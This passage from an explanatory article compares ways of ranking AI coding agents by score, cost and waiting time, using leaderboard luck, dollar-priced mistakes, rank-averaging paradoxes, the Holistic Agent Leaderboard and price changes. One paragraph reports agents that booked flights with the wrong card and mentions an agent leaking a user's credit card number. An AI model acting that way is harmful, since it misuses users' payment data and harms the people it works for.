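Another problem with the highest-score rule is that the top system is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this effect by ranking the systems again on many random samples of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, two of the 173 systems tied for first at 79.2%, of which an estimated 0.9 points came from luck. Of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025, 7 were smaller than 0.9 points. With 50 tasks instead of 500, luck would usually add more.

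The same setup can solve different tasks when it is run again. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Shandong University ran coding agents on 45 hard tasks. Rerunning an unchanged setup changed the outcome on a median of 13% of the tasks across setups, the same share as replacing the software around the model.

### What ratios and thresholds reward

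Score per dollar can rank a cheap agent highly even if it fails most tests. An agent that passed 10% of the tests for 5 cents would beat all eight setups by this measure. The ratios in the supplier example and in MASBench have the same problem.

Dividing the extra cost by the extra points is more useful. Here it is for each step along the frontier:

| Step | Extra points | Extra cost | Cost per extra point |
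|---|---|---|---|
| Sol's single agent to Sol's team (both medium effort) | 7.3 | $1.85 | $0.25 |
| Sol's team to Opus's single agent (both medium effort) | 6.6 | $1.01 | $0.15 |
| Opus's medium-effort single agent to its max-effort team | 1.7 | $117.92 | $69 |

Each additional point costs less in the step from Sol's team to Opus's single agent than in the step up to Sol's team. Anyone willing to pay for Sol's team should therefore choose Opus's single agent, unless the extra 8 minutes matter.

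A threshold treats a near miss as a complete failure. With a threshold of 90%, Sol's max-effort single agent fails at 89.0%, just as its medium-effort one does at 77.6%. Small changes to the threshold can also be expensive. Raising it from 91% to 92% increases the cost of the cheapest qualifying setup from $4.08 to $122.

Time limits work the same way. Opus's medium-effort single agent would miss a 20-minute limit by 18 seconds but win easily with a 21-minute limit. As with MAC-Bench's token caps, a setup gets no credit for finishing early. The times here are medians, so half the applications took longer. A setup that passes the 15-minute rule may therefore still miss a 15-minute deadline on many applications.

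Thresholds make sense when there is a real limit, such as a fixed budget or a deadline. *ParetoSaddler* (2026), which presents a method for tuning the software around an agent, treats finding a whole frontier and finding the cheapest system above a quality threshold as separate goals.

### Putting a price on mistakes and waiting

A weighted sum counts every measure and lets a good result on one make up for a bad result on another, but the choice depends on the units. Suppose a developer subtracts cost from score. With cost in dollars, Opus's medium-effort single agent wins with 91.5 − 4.08 = 87.4. Switching to cents multiplies the weight on cost by 100, and Sol's medium-effort single agent wins instead, with 77.6 − 122 = −44.4.

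Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, avoid arbitrary units by putting everything in dollars, which also ranks the systems that a frontier leaves unranked. Their formula for one answer is

total cost = cost of running the model + price of waiting × time + price of a mistake (if the answer is wrong)

The price of a mistake is what the user would pay to avoid one. There can also be a price for getting no answer.

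The prices assigned to mistakes and waiting can change which model is best. Zellinger and Thomson found that, on hard mathematics problems, if waiting was free, models that reason at length were the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.01. If waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10.

The hard part is finding the right price. For a wrong medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start from malpractice suits. They assume a payout of $500,000, one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, a genuine error behind two-thirds of suits, and an error in 1 diagnosis out of 100:

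$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100) ≈ $333

This counts only what doctors and insurers pay after a lawsuit. It leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital that cares about its patients should use a much higher price.

The same method works for the web applications. If a programmer who costs $60 an hour needs one minute to repair each percentage point of failed tests, each missing point costs $1. The last column adds $1 for each minute that someone waits for the agents, approximated by the median times.

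| Setup | AI cost plus repairs | With waiting at $1 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium effort, single agent | $23.62 | $36.02 |
| Sol, medium effort, team | $18.17 | $30.07 |
| Opus, medium effort, single agent | $12.58 | $32.88 |
| Opus, max effort, team | $128.80 | $302.90 |

Opus's single agent is the best choice if the programmer can do other work while it runs, and Sol's team is the best choice if the programmer has to wait. The two are equally good when waiting costs about 67 cents a minute.

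Exact prices are often unnecessary. If waiting is free, Opus's medium-effort single agent is the best choice whenever a missing point costs between $0.21 and $69, a range that probably covers most real projects. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people who automate meaningful work should typically use the most powerful model available, because mistakes cost more than computation. But the $122 team is worth its price only if each missing point costs more than $69.

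### How a third system can reverse an order

Some leaderboards avoid units by ranking the systems on each task and averaging the ranks. The order of two systems can then depend on which others are in the comparison. Suppose system A beats system B on three tasks out of five, so A has the better average rank. If system C then enters and finishes last on those three tasks but between B and A on the other two, A's average rank becomes 1.8 and B's becomes 1.6, which puts B ahead although neither system's results have changed.

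| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C enters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B, before C enters | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, with C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B, with C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |

Adding C moves B ahead of A, although A and B have not changed and C is worse than B on every task. C comes between them on the two tasks where A loses to B, so those losses now count for more.

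*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations* (2023) reports a comparison in which replacing one method with another moved the method DrCIF ahead of InceptionTime and made the difference between them statistically significant. A researcher could therefore improve a favored method's rank by adding weaker versions of it to the comparison.

The same thing happens when people average ranks over different measures. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models by accuracy, speed and length of output on exam questions in 57 subjects. In world history, Claude 3 Opus came third of 15 and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude. GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth and Claude fell to fifth. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

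Adding setups to the comparison also changes which one ranks first for the web applications. If we rank only the four frontier setups on score, cost and time, Sol's medium-effort team has the best average rank (2.0) and Opus's medium-effort single agent is third (2.67). Among all eight setups, the Opus agent is first (2.67) and Sol's team is second (3.33). The four added setups are all worse than the Opus agent on every measure, so its ranks don't change. But they all scored higher than Sol's team, which falls from third to seventh on score.

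Another approach is to compare systems in pairs and prefer the one that does better on at least two of the three measures: score, price and time. Sol's medium-effort team beats each of the other seven setups on two of the three. But price and time usually rise together, so this method comes close to counting the same advantage twice.

Votes can also form a cycle. On formal logic questions, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. Such cycles occurred in 51 of the 57 subjects.

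The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can avoid all such problems. With at least three systems and two measures, no method can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- It always gives a consistent order.
- If every measure favors one system over another, so does the combined ranking.
- The order of two systems doesn't depend on a third.
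- No single measure always decides the result.

Gordienko and colleagues stress that the measures in a real benchmark don't produce every possible set of rankings, and that voting works well for some patterns of rankings. In one such pattern, the models can be placed in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked, 1,426 fit this pattern in all 57 subjects.

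Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only ranks. A sum in dollars also uses the size of each difference, and if the dollar values of score and time are fixed in advance, adding a new system can't reverse the order of two existing ones.

### Why researchers began to report cost

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) did much to make the case for reporting an agent's cost beside its accuracy. In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy alone can't show progress, because developers can often raise it just by running a model more times. Researchers can address this by comparing agents at matched compute or by plotting accuracy against cost.

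"AI Agents That Matter" compared three elaborate agent designs, Reflexion, LDB and LATS, with some very simple methods on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. One of these simple methods, warming, runs a model up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until the code passes the example tests. None of the elaborate designs was significantly more accurate than warming, but Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more, and LATS cost over 50 times more. None of the papers that introduced these designs had reported cost as a main result.

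Kapoor and colleagues also use a stricter frontier, which leaves out any agent that falls below the straight line between two others, even if no single agent beats it. A user can get any cost and accuracy on that line by sending some tasks to one of the two agents and the rest to the other.

Sol's medium-effort team is below the line. A developer who gave 65% of the applications to Opus's medium-effort single agent and 35% to Sol's medium-effort single agent would pay the same $3.07 on average and could expect a score of 86.6%, compared with the team's 84.9%. Sol's team is therefore never the best choice when waiting time doesn't matter, whatever dollar value the developer puts on a missing point.

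Some later studies of agent teams routinely report resource use. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy, tokens and running time for systems of one to seven agents. Token use and running time rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents, but accuracy peaked at five.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Many of the same researchers then built a leaderboard around the idea, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). They ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. HAL compares models and the software around them, rather than teams of different sizes. For each benchmark, it plots accuracy against cost and marks the frontier.

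On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. The most expensive model was on it in only one of the nine benchmarks, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven. On a web-browsing test, two setups differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

HAL's frontier starts from zero accuracy at zero cost, because a user can always decide not to use an agent. Because the frontier starts there and is made of straight lines, it always includes the system with the highest accuracy per dollar. Some models on the frontier may therefore be cheap but not good enough for the user's purpose.

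HAL doesn't report time, so the 15-minute rule can't be applied to its results. HAL runs many tasks at once, and providers' rate limits can slow the agents, so the recorded times wouldn't match normal use.

Accuracy and cost also don't measure how bad a failure is. An agent that gives no answer and one that leaks a user's credit card number both score zero on the task. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong card, and they recommend that leaderboards include analysis of run records as well as scores.

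Princeton University's *HAL* website now reports 26,597 runs and has a separate section on reliability, but the team has paused adding new models. Each model's page, such as *Claude Opus 4.5*, lists its accuracy, its cost and whether it is on the frontier. That yes-or-no label doesn't show whether a model narrowly missed the frontier or whether luck affected its result, and it goes out of date as newer models appear elsewhere.

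Vals AI's more current *Vals Index* ranks models by accuracy but also lists cost, tokens and time. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 70.1% at $17.94 per test, while Gemini 4 Neon, in third place, scores 69.2% at $7.40 and is 12 minutes faster.

### When prices change faster than benchmarks

A common objection to reporting cost is that prices change. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release, which would move o3 on every chart of accuracy and cost even though the model was no better.

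In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues say that the right measure of cost depends on who will use it. Researchers comparing designs may prefer a measure that doesn't change, such as the amount of computation, while buyers want to know the current price. The paper recommends publishing the numbers of input and output tokens so that anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change.

The choice between tokens and dollars affects which models are on the frontier. On HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when efficiency was measured in tokens, but in only one when it was measured in dollars.

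Recalculating the cost is harder than it sounds. Srinivasan and Menzies did it for HAL's own runs. In 16 runs with o3, the published cost was five times too high by current prices, because it used the old ones. In another run, the records had apparently counted cached tokens twice, and a cost of $41.76 appeared as $489.29. Providers charge different rates for new input, for storing text in the cache and for reading it back, so they use

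cost = new input × its price + cache reads × their price + cache writes × their price + output × its price

A report that gives only total input tokens doesn't include enough information to make this choice. It would be especially misleading for the web applications, where most of the extra cost of using a team was cached input.

A modest price change could alter the choice between Opus's medium-effort single agent and Sol's medium-effort team. If Anthropic cut its prices by 25%, Opus's agent would cost $3.06, a cent less than Sol's team, and would still score 6.6 points higher. Sol's team would then be on the frontier only because it is faster.

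Costs on a benchmark can also differ from costs in use. Kapoor and colleagues looked at a test in which a model reads a novel once and answers all the questions about it together. A system that looks up only the relevant passages cost half as much. But people usually ask one question at a time, so the first model has to reread the whole novel for every question, and the lookup system costs less than one-twentieth as much.

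### How much to spend on choosing

Comparing setups also costs money. Based on the average costs in the table, running all eight on 50 applications cost about $8,800, of which Opus's max-effort team accounted for $6,100. A developer with a small project might spend more on finding the best setup than on using it.

Srinivasan and Menzies tested a cheaper method called successive halving. The developer spends the same small amount on every setup, drops the half with the lower scores, spends more on each of the rest and repeats. Running all 34 setups on every software repair task cost $5,400. With $354, successive halving had about an 80% chance of finding a setup within the user's price limit that wasn't significantly worse than the best affordable one.

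That standard is lenient, because a small benchmark can't distinguish between many of the candidates. With a quarter of the full budget, the method found the most accurate affordable setup 60.5% of the time, and its picks averaged 1.4 points below the best.

The simulation also assumed that the developer knows each task's cost before running it. Successive halving was the cheapest method, or tied for cheapest, on all seven benchmarks with that knowledge, but was cheapest on only four without it. Because every setup gets the same amount of money, an expensive one gets fewer tries. When the budget is very small, the method can drop a setup like the $122 team before it has finished a single task.
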